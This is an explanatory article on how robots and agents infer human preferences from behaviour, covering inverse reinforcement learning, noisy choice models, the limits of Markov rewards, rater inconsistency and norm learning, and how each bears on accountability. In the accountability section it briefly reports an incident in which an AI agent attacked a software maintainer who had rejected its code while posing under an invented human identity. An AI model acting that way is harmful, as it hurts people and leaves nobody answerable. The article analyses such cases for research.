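# Explaining and correcting agents that learn preferences by observing people

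## How agents learn preferences from behaviour, and what it takes to explain and correct them

Preference learning from behaviour is a family of methods that robots and software agents use to infer what people want from what they do. The evidence can be a demonstration of a task, a choice between two options, an edit to a draft, or a hand that pushes a moving robot aside. The alternative, having a programmer write the goal down in advance, is hard to do well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a hand-written goal as more evidence about what its writer intended.

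An agent that learns preferences by observing people acts on a guess about what someone wants. The people around it will want to know why it acted as it did, and to correct it when the guess is wrong. In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz argued that preferences inferred from behaviour alone cannot support accountability, and other researchers have been responding to that argument, directly or indirectly, ever since.

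### States, trajectories and rewards

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. While concentrating on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, the person doesn't manage to control the cup's distance from a nearby laptop, so that distance varies widely across the demonstrations. When the arm later works alone, it reliably keeps the cup upright but swings it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

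A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm's joints, the cup and the laptop. An action is what the arm does next, such as turning a joint by a few degrees. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from pick-up to set-down. The arm's policy is the rule for choosing its action in each state.

A reward function scores states or trajectories by how desirable they are. Researchers usually build it out of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. For a simulated version of the coffee task, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used the gripper's horizontal distance to the laptop, its horizontal distance to the person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Each feature gets a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts, and the score is the weighted sum:

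reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

with each feature added up along the whole trajectory. If the weight on laptop distance is zero, then as far as the score goes the laptop might as well not be there. The same holds for anything the designers never listed as a feature, however much the person minds about it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two uses for the inferred reward. An engineer can use it to make the arm copy a demonstrator, in which case it needn't match the demonstrator's real aims as long as the arm copies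 well. It can also be used to learn what those aims are, which does require a match. An arm that justifies itself by citing the inferred reward falls under the second, more demanding use.

Behaviour never settles the reward on its own. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and so an IRL method has to add assumptions, starting with one about how people choose. Early work assumed that they choose perfectly, which fails as soon as a demonstrator takes one clumsy path. The usual replacement is the noisy choice model (the technical name is Boltzmann rationality), under which better options are more likely and no option is impossible:

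P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward of the trajectory)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over every option the person had gives the probabilities. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best.

The same formula handles pairwise comparisons, where the agent shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. Jeon and colleagues made the point that very different kinds of feedback fit this model once one specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. A comparison has two explicit options, whereas the options in a demonstration are all the trajectories the person might have shown, which are never listed. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference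 between the two rewards matters. This model also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models towards outputs that people prefer. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice in RLHF is to hold β fixed and treat every departure from the reward as uniform random noise.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several reasons for using an exponential. One is that it gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond certain facts about observed behaviour. Another is that it describes a person who has to spend effort to find out which option is best. But other models of noisy choice are just as plausible on their face, and marketing researchers often prefer one that adds random error to the value of each option. Skalse and Abate write that all the standard models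 are far simpler than the real relation between what people want and what they do, and that data from real people differ observably from data that the models generate. The exponential formula is therefore a convenience, and we should expect it to be wrong about any particular person.

### Two routes past a laptop

Suppose the cup-carrying arm has two routes. Route A has length 1 and passes the laptop; route B has length 2 and avoids it. The reward for a route is minus its length, minus a penalty w if it passes the laptop, so A's reward is −1 − w and B's is −2. The arm's designers don't know w. Assume that it is equally likely to be 0 (the laptop doesn't matter) or 3 (it matters a good deal), and that β = 1.

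Now a person carries the cup across and takes B. Under the noisy choice model the probability of that is

P(B) = exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−1 − w))

| | If w = 0 | If w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of route A | −1 | −4 |
| Reward of route B | −2 | −2 |
| Probability that the person picks B | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Belief before seeing the choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after seeing B | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior belief by the probability of the observed choice and rescales the results to sum to one: 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. If the person had taken A, belief in w = 3 would have dropped to 0.14.

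One observation is enough to determine which route an arm that maximises average reward will take. If it sees B, the penalty averages about 2.3, so route A scores −3.3 on average against −2 for B, and the arm takes the long way round. If it sees A, the penalty averages 0.42 and the arm goes past the laptop.

The designers have to choose or estimate β, and its value strongly affects how the robot responds to a mistake. Suppose the person minds about the laptop (w = 3) but absent-mindedly takes the short route once. With β = 1, the probability the robot gives to the true value falls to 0.14, which a few later observations can correct. With β = 5, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*: when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks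 exponentially as the assumed β goes up. They advise designers to guess low if they have to guess. It is better to measure β by asking the person to pursue a goal that the robot already knows and fitting β to what they do. In their tests, a fitted β did much better than the default of 1 when people's feedback was very noisy.

The inferred preference also depends on the list of options. Suppose the model includes a third route, an inch to the side of A, with the same length and the same laptop. If the person still takes B, belief in w = 3 comes out at 0.84 instead of 0.77, because the formula counts the near-duplicate as another tempting option that the person turned down. The belief changes only because the model divides the table into more routes. Jeon and colleagues warn that designers may get an unstated set of options wrong and so infer the wrong reward.

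### Reasons, norms and corrections

The person may have taken B because they were afraid of a spill, because the office has a rule against drinks near computers, or because they have always gone round the table that way. Each explanation yields the same choice and the same 0.77, but they predict different choices when circumstances change. If the cup has a lid, the person has much less fear of a spill, but the office rule still applies. The rule stops applying if they take the cup home, where they would still fear a spill. Neither change affects the habit. Behaviourist preference inference, the target in 2017, takes observed behaviour as its only evidence of what people want and doesn't represent their reasons or norms.

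If somebody asks why the arm took B, a true answer is that B scored −2, A scored −3.3 on average, and the arm takes the higher score. This is a causal explanation because it names what produced the action. "Coffee would ruin the laptop" is a justification. A justification gives a norm or reason that shows why a decision is good and, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes, need not describe how the decision came about. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward".

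People, too, can do something there is good reason to do, but for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not her reason. A robot's explanation has the same defect if it gives a good reason that played no part in the robot's choice. Explanations therefore need to be faithful, meaning that the reasons they state are the ones that produced the action.

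Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that a single reward number obscures the differences between kinds of reasons. In a standard example they borrow, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, and it explains why the friend is owed an apology. A weighted sum keeps a little of this structure. From it, one can tell that the arm accepted an extra unit of length to avoid an average penalty of 2.3, but not whether the penalty stands for a danger, a duty or a taste.

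A norm differs from a preference, which can belong to one person who is free to drop it. A norm is a shared expectation about what must, may or must not be done; people can break it, and it can conflict with other norms. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, argues that a norm is not the same thing as a pattern of behaviour. She brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it too.

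Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by observation, because when everybody obeys one there is usually nothing to see. Some norms show up only in what people do to get around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study of starving Ik hunters who hunted alone so that they would not have to share a catch. A learner that watched them could easily conclude that the Ik like to hunt alone.

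Corrections also differ in how long they last. A person can lift the arm off route A once, or change the arm's value of w so that it takes B tomorrow as well. Jeon and colleagues found that most work on physical corrections had changed the robot's path but not its reward function. They think a push should also count as evidence about what the person wants more generally, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that update the weights from pushes while the robot moves. Changing w is excessive if a visitor has left a laptop on the table for an hour, but if the laptop is always there, a person who doesn't change w will have to push the arm aside every morning.

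### Accountability

Most writers on AI borrow their definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a boss. The actor has to explain and defend its actions to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict may have consequences for the actor.

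The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information doesn't meet it, because no particular body has to scrutinise what is published. Some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but Bovens includes consequences because their possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on language models, also includes the standards the forum judges by, and counts the relation as absent if any element is missing.

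If the arm spills coffee over the laptop, the arm can't be the accountable actor. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) observe in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and that it feels no remorse. Blaming the machine therefore leaves nobody answerable. They examine a case where this happened, in which an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and outsiders could not identify the person who ran it. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that the forum should question a responsible party, meaning whoever develops or operates the AI, and that any sanction should aim at a better system.

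The requirements for the arm itself are modest and technical. It must keep enough information for someone to reconstruct what it did, give the reasons that actually influenced its actions, and allow people to change it after the verdict.

People are responsible for the rest. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) expects developers, deployers, manufacturers and users to be able to explain things like the models and data they used, the intended use and the possible malfunctions. The arm's makers should therefore be able to explain why they set β to 1, why they allowed only two values of w, which routes they counted as options, and whether they had thought of laptops. The person who carried the cup along route B made none of those decisions, but users are responsible for what they showed the arm, where they used it, and whether they let it carry on after seeing it pass close to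 the laptop.

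## What behaviour alone does not reveal, and why that matters for accountability

Anyone who builds an agent that learns from people has to decide early whether an inferred reward function is all it needs. The 2017 critique answered a proposal by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they suggested that an AI system might come to share human values through IRL, by watching what people do and inferring their preferences. They also named another possibility, a system inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) quotes both possibilities side by side.

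Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that an agent that only watches people learns too little to account for what it does. They acknowledge the appeal of IRL, since written rules seem too rigid to carry over between settings and an agent that starts with a fixed reward may find a way to tamper with it.

### What people ask about an action

When people judge one another's actions, they consider things that a recording of the behaviour would not show. Suppose someone opens a fire hydrant and floods the street. Whether others blame them depends partly on whether they meant to flood it. It also depends on their reasons, which may be only to get water out of the hydrant or may include saving a house. Norms matter too, and they can conflict, as when a fire breaks out during a drought and the city has restricted water use. Blame also depends on counterfactuals,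 such as whether the person would have opened the hydrant if nothing had been burning.

Arnold and colleagues point out that if someone asks a robot why it is standing in a queue, it could describe what it has learned about standing in line, give its purpose (it wants a ticket) or cite the norm ("this is how a line works"). An agent that has only tracked how people behave near ticket counters can describe what it learned, but it can't give a purpose or cite a norm.

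They complain that IRL offers no values, rules or inferences that someone could inspect and change, which is too strong. The cup-carrying arm has a penalty w for passing the laptop, and anybody with access can read and change it, though the weight doesn't record why the laptop matters. The complaint fits better where the reward isn't a handful of named weights. Kasenberg put it more carefully in a blog post of the same year, *AI Ethics* (2017), writing that IRL relates some numbers to other numbers, and that this relation gets harder to read as the agent's description of states and actions grows.

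They also want people to be able to correct an agent while it acts, so that a slip doesn't grow into an accident. They ask how an agent that only reproduces behaviour it has seen will respond to its own mistakes. If a demonstrator never spills the coffee, for example, the agent never sees what to do about a spill. Robot arms that revise their weights when a person pushes them partly address this problem, but a push can only change weights that the arm already has.

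### A shoplifter as teacher

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem of bad examples with ShopWorld, a toy simulation. An agent with 50 dollars stands in a shop near a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to it. It can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. If it leaves with the trinket without paying, the shop catches it with a small probability p, in which case it loses 100. Each step in the shop also carries a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring this penalty, buying brings 60 − 30 = 30, while stealing brings 60 − 100p on average. An agent that maximises reward therefore steals whenever p is below 0.3, and an IRL agent that learns from it will learn to steal.

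The learner correctly infers that the thief wants the trinket and doesn't mind stealing it. The mistake is to treat what the thief wants as a guide to what the learner should do. This is Kim and colleagues' main objection to learning ethics from behaviour. They argue that no description of what people do yields a conclusion about what anyone ought to do without a premise about what is right. Learning only from good people doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone needs a standard for picking them. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which irrelevant factors shifted even professional ethicists' judgements. Arnold and colleagues grant that every method of learning morals by observation shares the problem, but they think it is worse for IRL because IRL's opacity makes it hard to retrain the agent by other means, such as talking to it.

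An honest customer's behaviour is a better example to learn from, but it is still ambiguous. If p is 0.4, stealing brings 20 and buying brings 30, so a calculating customer pays as reliably as an honest one. The two would behave differently if the shop's cameras broke, but a learner that watched them only while the cameras worked can't tell which of them it is copying. The learner also can't control what it sees. Arnold and colleagues observe that people have norms partly so that nobody has to try everything out, and a robot shouldn't have to learn by trial and error that stabbing people is wrong.

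### A rule that depends on the step before

The most precise part of the critique is a puzzle with three states. The letters p, q, r and s stand for facts that are true in some states but not others.

| State | What holds there | Available moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | p | a0, which leads to s1 |
| s1 | q | a1, which leads to s2; a2, which leads to s0 |
| s2 | r and s | a0, which leads to s1 |

Two norms apply. Whenever p holds, q must hold at the next step and r at the step after that. Whenever s holds, q must hold at the next step and r must not hold at the step after that.

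For example, a robot might carry trays along a corridor (s1) between a kitchen (s0) and a dining room (s2). In the corridor, it should keep moving away from the room it just left, so the right move there alternates between a1 and a2.

An ordinary reward function, called a Markov reward, scores each step using only the agent's current state, the action it takes and the state it reaches. For any such reward, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. In the corridor, such a policy always picks a1 or always picks a2, so it can't satisfy both norms.

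Arnold and colleagues say that the policy fails half the time. That is right if one tests it on the demonstrator's own visits to the corridor, which begin equally often at each end. A robot that follows the policy does much worse, because its choices determine which end it enters from next. If it always picks a1, it gets the first trip from the kitchen right and then shuttles between the corridor and the dining room forever, breaking the second norm every time. If it always picks a2, it keeps returning to the kitchen with the trays.

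Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the robot picks a1 with probability x whenever it is in the corridor. In the long run it arrives there from the dining room a fraction x of the time, since a1 is what sends it to the dining room, and from the kitchen the remaining 1 − x. It ought to pick a1 after the kitchen and a2 after the dining room, so the share of correct moves is

(1 − x) × x + x × (1 − x) = 2x(1 − x)

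This reaches its maximum of one half at x = 0.5 and drops to 18% at x = 0.9. An IRL agent that uses the noisy choice model would end up at the maximum. It sees the demonstrator pick a1 and a2 equally often in the corridor, concludes that the demonstrator doesn't care which, and chooses each with probability one half. More demonstrations would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. A Markov reward determines which actions are optimal in each state, and any mixture of those actions is equally good. If a1 and a2 are each sometimes right in the corridor, the reward has to make both optimal whenever the agent is there.

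Adding one bit of memory fixes this. If the robot records which end of the corridor it came from, the corridor splits into two states. The demonstrator does the same thing every time in each state, and a reward of 1 for the right move in each makes full compliance the best policy. IRL could learn that easily. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this fix, which they called "moral splitting", and reply that whatever process adds the bit lies outside IRL. Kasenberg gives the example of rent in *AI Ethics*. Whether a tenant has to pay today depends on whether they have already paid this month, but a learner that watches tenants can't determine beforehand that it needs to track this fact. Storing its whole history wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then never be in the same state twice and would have nothing to generalise from.

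So the obstacle was how the state was described, and rewards can in principle express a norm about sequences. But someone had to know that the last room mattered, and knowing that is a good part of knowing the norm. If a designer isn't sure which of twenty yes-or-no facts about the past matter and includes them all, the number of states is multiplied by about a million. The alternative is to have the learner search for the right fact. Arnold and colleagues themselves suggest using examples of obeying and breaking a rule to infer a finite automaton, a small machine whose internal states record only as much of the past as the rule needs. That seems little different from an IRL method that learns which facts about the past to keep.

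Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a designer cannot convey some tasks to an agent through any Markov reward. They found examples among all three kinds of task they studied: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction", if the state records only the agent's position on a grid. Another requires an agent with two actions to use each of them in exactly one of two states. For example, a household may want clean cups on one shelf and dirty cups on the other, without minding which shelf is which. Any reward that makes both acceptable arrangements best also makes putting all the cups on one shelf equally good.

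These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 at a time, and nearly every batch included some sets that no reward could express. There were more of these when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. The researchers also found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward inferred in one building may not work in the next.

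They do, however, give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies and a full model of the environment, and a designer who could supply that list would have less need for IRL. They leave rewards that depend on history to later work and warn that the number of histories grows quickly.

### The second-largest slice

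Economists encountered a version of this problem decades ago. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In his example, a guest chooses a small slice of cake over a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered. Her preference between the small and medium slices seems to reverse because of a slice she doesn't take. Her choices make sense once we know that she wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice, which she thinks is rude.

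The noisy choice model gets this badly wrong if it has one reward for each size of slice. No set of rewards can rank small above medium and also medium above small, so the best fit to the guest's two choices gives both sizes the same reward. It gives the large slice the lowest reward possible, because she left that slice on the plate. The agent concludes that she is indifferent between small and medium slices and strongly dislikes large ones. If it later serves her at home, where taking the large slice wouldn't be rude, it will still avoid giving it to her.

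A common reply is that the example describes the options badly. Taking a medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different act from taking one when there is a larger slice, and once the two are distinguished, her choices are consistent. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the options as they are and define rationality relative to a norm, so that a rational person takes the best option the norm allows. Either way, the economist has to supply the norm, much as the designer of the tray robot has to supply the last room. The reversal alone doesn't show that a norm is at work. A diner might order chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, because the diner takes frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook steak well.

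### What people want and how they go about getting it

An IRL method's assumption about how people choose introduces a further ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link from what people want to what they do a planner. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a reward function and a planner. They prove that there is no unique way to do this, even for an observer who can already predict what the person will do in every state, because for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The table gives three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any person's behaviour.

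| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and do what the person does |

The noisy choice model has the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend on β multiplied by the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A person who takes the long route B with probability 0.88 may prefer to keep coffee away from the laptop and usually act on that preference, or may prefer to carry coffee past it and usually act against that preference.

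Favouring simpler pairs does little to rule out such contrived readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair. Any pair that reproduces the person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. The three pairs in the table contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Flipping the signs in a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length. The sensible pair itself is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to record exactly how biased the person is and when. For instance, people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture based on informal arguments, and program length depends to some extent on the programming language.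 Even without that conjecture, simplicity gives an agent almost no basis for telling a reward from its negative, so the agent might do the exact opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this "no reason for despair". People read one another's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, and an agent can have such assumptions too. One is that β is positive, meaning that people tend towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, referring to beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, not to social norms such as queueing. This matters for accountability because part of what a robot "learned" about a person came from its designers, who will have to defend that part on grounds other than the person's behaviour.

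### Slightly wrong models of the person

Designers may make a sensible assumption that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's earlier work on this question could only classify an inferred reward as equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. It examines errors in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and in the model of how actions change the world. In both cases, any error, however small, removes every guarantee that the inferred reward lies within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

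The reason is easiest to see for the discount rate. Add to the reward a bonus for entering each state and a charge for leaving it, adjusted for one step of delay:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount rate and Φ can assign any number to each state. The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later, so the bonuses don't change behaviour and no observer can tell whether they are there. But the two cancel only at the person's own discount rate. If a learner assumes a rate of 0.96 when the true rate is 0.95, a remainder is left, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, that remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

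Small errors in the observed policy can cause similar problems. Someone with a very faint preference for passing the laptop behaves almost exactly like someone with a very faint preference for avoiding it, so a little noise in the data can lead the agent to infer the opposite preference.

β is an exception. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong β does no harm at all, whereas the laptop example, and the work by Ghosal and colleagues, suggested that it matters a great deal. The results are compatible. An observer who knows the person's whole policy and allows rewards of any size can get β wrong and merely infer a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor, which ranks policies the same way. An arm that has seen one careless trip past the laptop, and that considers only w = 0 and w = 3, can't make that adjustment.

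These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of small error, but they don't show that errors are usually large. Skalse and Abate suggest that it may help to restrict which rewards the learner considers. An arm that learns a reward over four named features, for example, can't give every state an arbitrary bonus. But the restriction may exclude the true reward. Skalse and Abate advise using IRL cautiously, examining what it has learned and combining it with other sources of data.

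### Labels with no preference behind them

Unlike in the cases so far, there may not always be a preference to find behind the ratings that developers use to train language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

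One study compared the scores that people gave to closely similar items in two datasets. People score a model's replies out of 100 in PRISM, and the harmfulness of prompts out of 100 in PluriHarms. A pair of similar items counted as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by 15 points or more. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and about 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harm, and rated much the same request in different words 0.

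Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They relied on their own reading of each case and selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general.

The PluriHarms results matter more for anyone who trains on such data, because the more inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. People with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. RLHF usually treats labels as reflecting a true reward with random noise, which does not account for a systematic difference like this. Ghafouri and colleagues argue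 against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering the raters would produce a better reward model.

Consistent raters can mislead as well. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning every time. Testing each rater's consistency will not reveal this difference, so a developer who says "people preferred this answer" may be combining judgments about different qualities.

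### What IRL can absorb

The simplest reply from defenders of IRL is that a good learner needn't commit to one reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend this idea to hand-written rewards. Their agent relies on the written reward in the situations the designer had in mind and stays unsure about it in others. An unsure agent can act cautiously, treat a correction as new information, or ask. This is a real answer to the charge that IRL leaves people no way to correct the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann also see value in staying close to agnostic, because an agent with a wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

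But an agent can only be uncertain among the possibilities it represents. The tray robot could start out treating every reward on its three states as possible, and after enough demonstrations it would still conclude that nobody cares which way it goes in the corridor.

A more ambitious reply builds norms into IRL. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, learn a separate reward function for each norm, together with an activation function that estimates how much each norm matters in the current context. The agent acts on the weighted sum

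reward = activation₀ × R₀ + activation₁ × R₁ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the task itself and the activations add up to 1. A privacy norm, for example, would be active when a domestic robot enters a bathroom and inactive when it enters the kitchen.

In one simulation, a robot waiter crossing a room to the kitchen should stop for guests who want something and keep away from those who don't. In another, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only if the runner stops there to rest. With five supply points and 500 demonstrations, the car using the method learned to help when the runner needed it and mostly stayed away otherwise, while a standard Bayesian form of IRL never learned the difference. Putting every combination of contexts into the state makes the computation grow exponentially, but Guo and colleagues reduced this to growth in proportion to the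 number of norms.

This partly meets the 2017 demands. An engineer can look up which norm was active when the waiter turned aside, though the norm is identified only by a number, and a small neural network determines when it applies. The method is also fast because it assumes that the context doesn't depend on what the agent does. That assumption holds for the thirsty guests, but it excludes the tray robot, because which norm applies in the corridor depends on the robot's route.

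Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined a goal the designer specifies with norms the agent learns from examples. In a simulated burning warehouse, the agent's official goal was to spend its time on a particular square, which could represent a task such as fighting the fire. In ten demonstrations, people ignored the square and went to lost workers instead. A second network learned to tell the demonstrators' moves from the agent's, and the agent earned reward for moves that looked like theirs. With a weight of 0.1 on the demonstrations and 0.9 on the official goal, the agent rescued workers and still achieved that goal.

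The weight is a setting that people can see and argue about. It is much harder to inspect what the network learned from the demonstrations. It may have learned that it should rescue people, or only that it should walk up to things that move. Peschl also assumed that the demonstrated norms agree with one another, and says that the learned reward would be inaccurate if they conflicted, as they might for the person with the hydrant in a drought.

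### Written rules miss cases too

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which explicit norms limit what the agent may do, and it maximises reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as well as possible. They call writing all of morality down by hand intractable. In a three-by-three grid with two goal squares, an ordinary agent heads for the upper-left one, which is easier to reach. After they add a single line that forbids that square, the agent learns to go to the upper-right one. Anyone can read, dispute or delete that line, which is much harder to do with a table of rewards.

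Kim and colleagues largely agree but ask what the agent should still learn from observation once the norms are in place. If it still learns ethical norms this way, it could again learn from the shoplifter's example. They would use observation only to supply facts. Ethical theory would provide the principles, each principle would yield a statement that must be true for an action to be acceptable, and machine learning would help check whether that statement is true. This protects the principles from bad examples, but designers still have to choose the principles and defend their choice.

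Inferring norms may also share the ambiguities of inferring rewards. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) compared the two approaches on demonstrators that followed explicit norms and on demonstrators that simply maximised a reward. They argue that norm inference can work even for the reward maximisers, in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. If so, a norm can fit behaviour that no norm produced. A learner that watches the calculating customer pay for the trinket might well infer the rule "always pay before leaving", which the customer has never believed. That rule is open to inspection and is better for a robot than anything the customer does believe, but it isn't why the customer paid.

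In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) wrote that there was no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, add that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its point, and that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches had addressed this problem. For example, a robot that obeys "no drinks near computers" to the letter might refuse to bring water to someone choking at their desk.

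Whether an inferred reward is enough therefore depends on what people will ask about the agent's behaviour. It may well be enough for a robot arm that carries cups around one person's kitchen, if the features are few and named and the person can push the arm aside. In an office with a rule about drinks, somebody will eventually ask whether the arm was following the rule, and they can't find that out from a weight of 3 on laptops.

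## Learning norms as explicit rules

If an office has a rule about drinks near computers, a robot could try to learn the rule itself instead of a weight on laptops. Norm inference means watching what people do and finding a statement in a formal language that accounts for it, such as "the cup is never near a laptop". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) introduced a method for this in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, and presented it as an answer to the critique of IRL that they wrote with Arnold the same year. They wanted a result that an instructor could read and correct, and that could cover rules about sequences of events.

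### Always, eventually, next and until

Their method expresses norms in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the fridge is open", using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" (→) and operators for time.

| Operator | When it is true | Everyday rule | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | The statement holds now and at every later step | Never put a drink near a computer | always (not drink near computer) |
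| eventually | The statement holds now or at some later step | Take the library book back | eventually (book returned) |
| next | The statement holds one step from now | Shut the fridge straight after opening it | always (fridge open → next fridge shut) |
| until | The second statement holds at some point, and the first holds at every step before that | Don't start eating until everyone has food | (not eating) until (everyone has food) |

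The operators can be nested. A single return makes "eventually (book returned)" true, so a library that lends more than one book needs "always (book borrowed → eventually book returned)". "Until" is stronger than in ordinary English because the second statement has to come true. If a kitchen fire prevents the meal from being served, the formula is false even though the guests did nothing wrong.

### Counting the steps that break a rule

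A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, which is too crude for learning. Someone who once rests a cup beside a laptop breaks the rule about drinks, and so does someone who keeps a cup there all year. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore count the steps that one would have to skip for the rule to hold:

violation cost = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the skipped steps t

Steps are numbered from 0, and γ is a discount rate below 1, which keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends.

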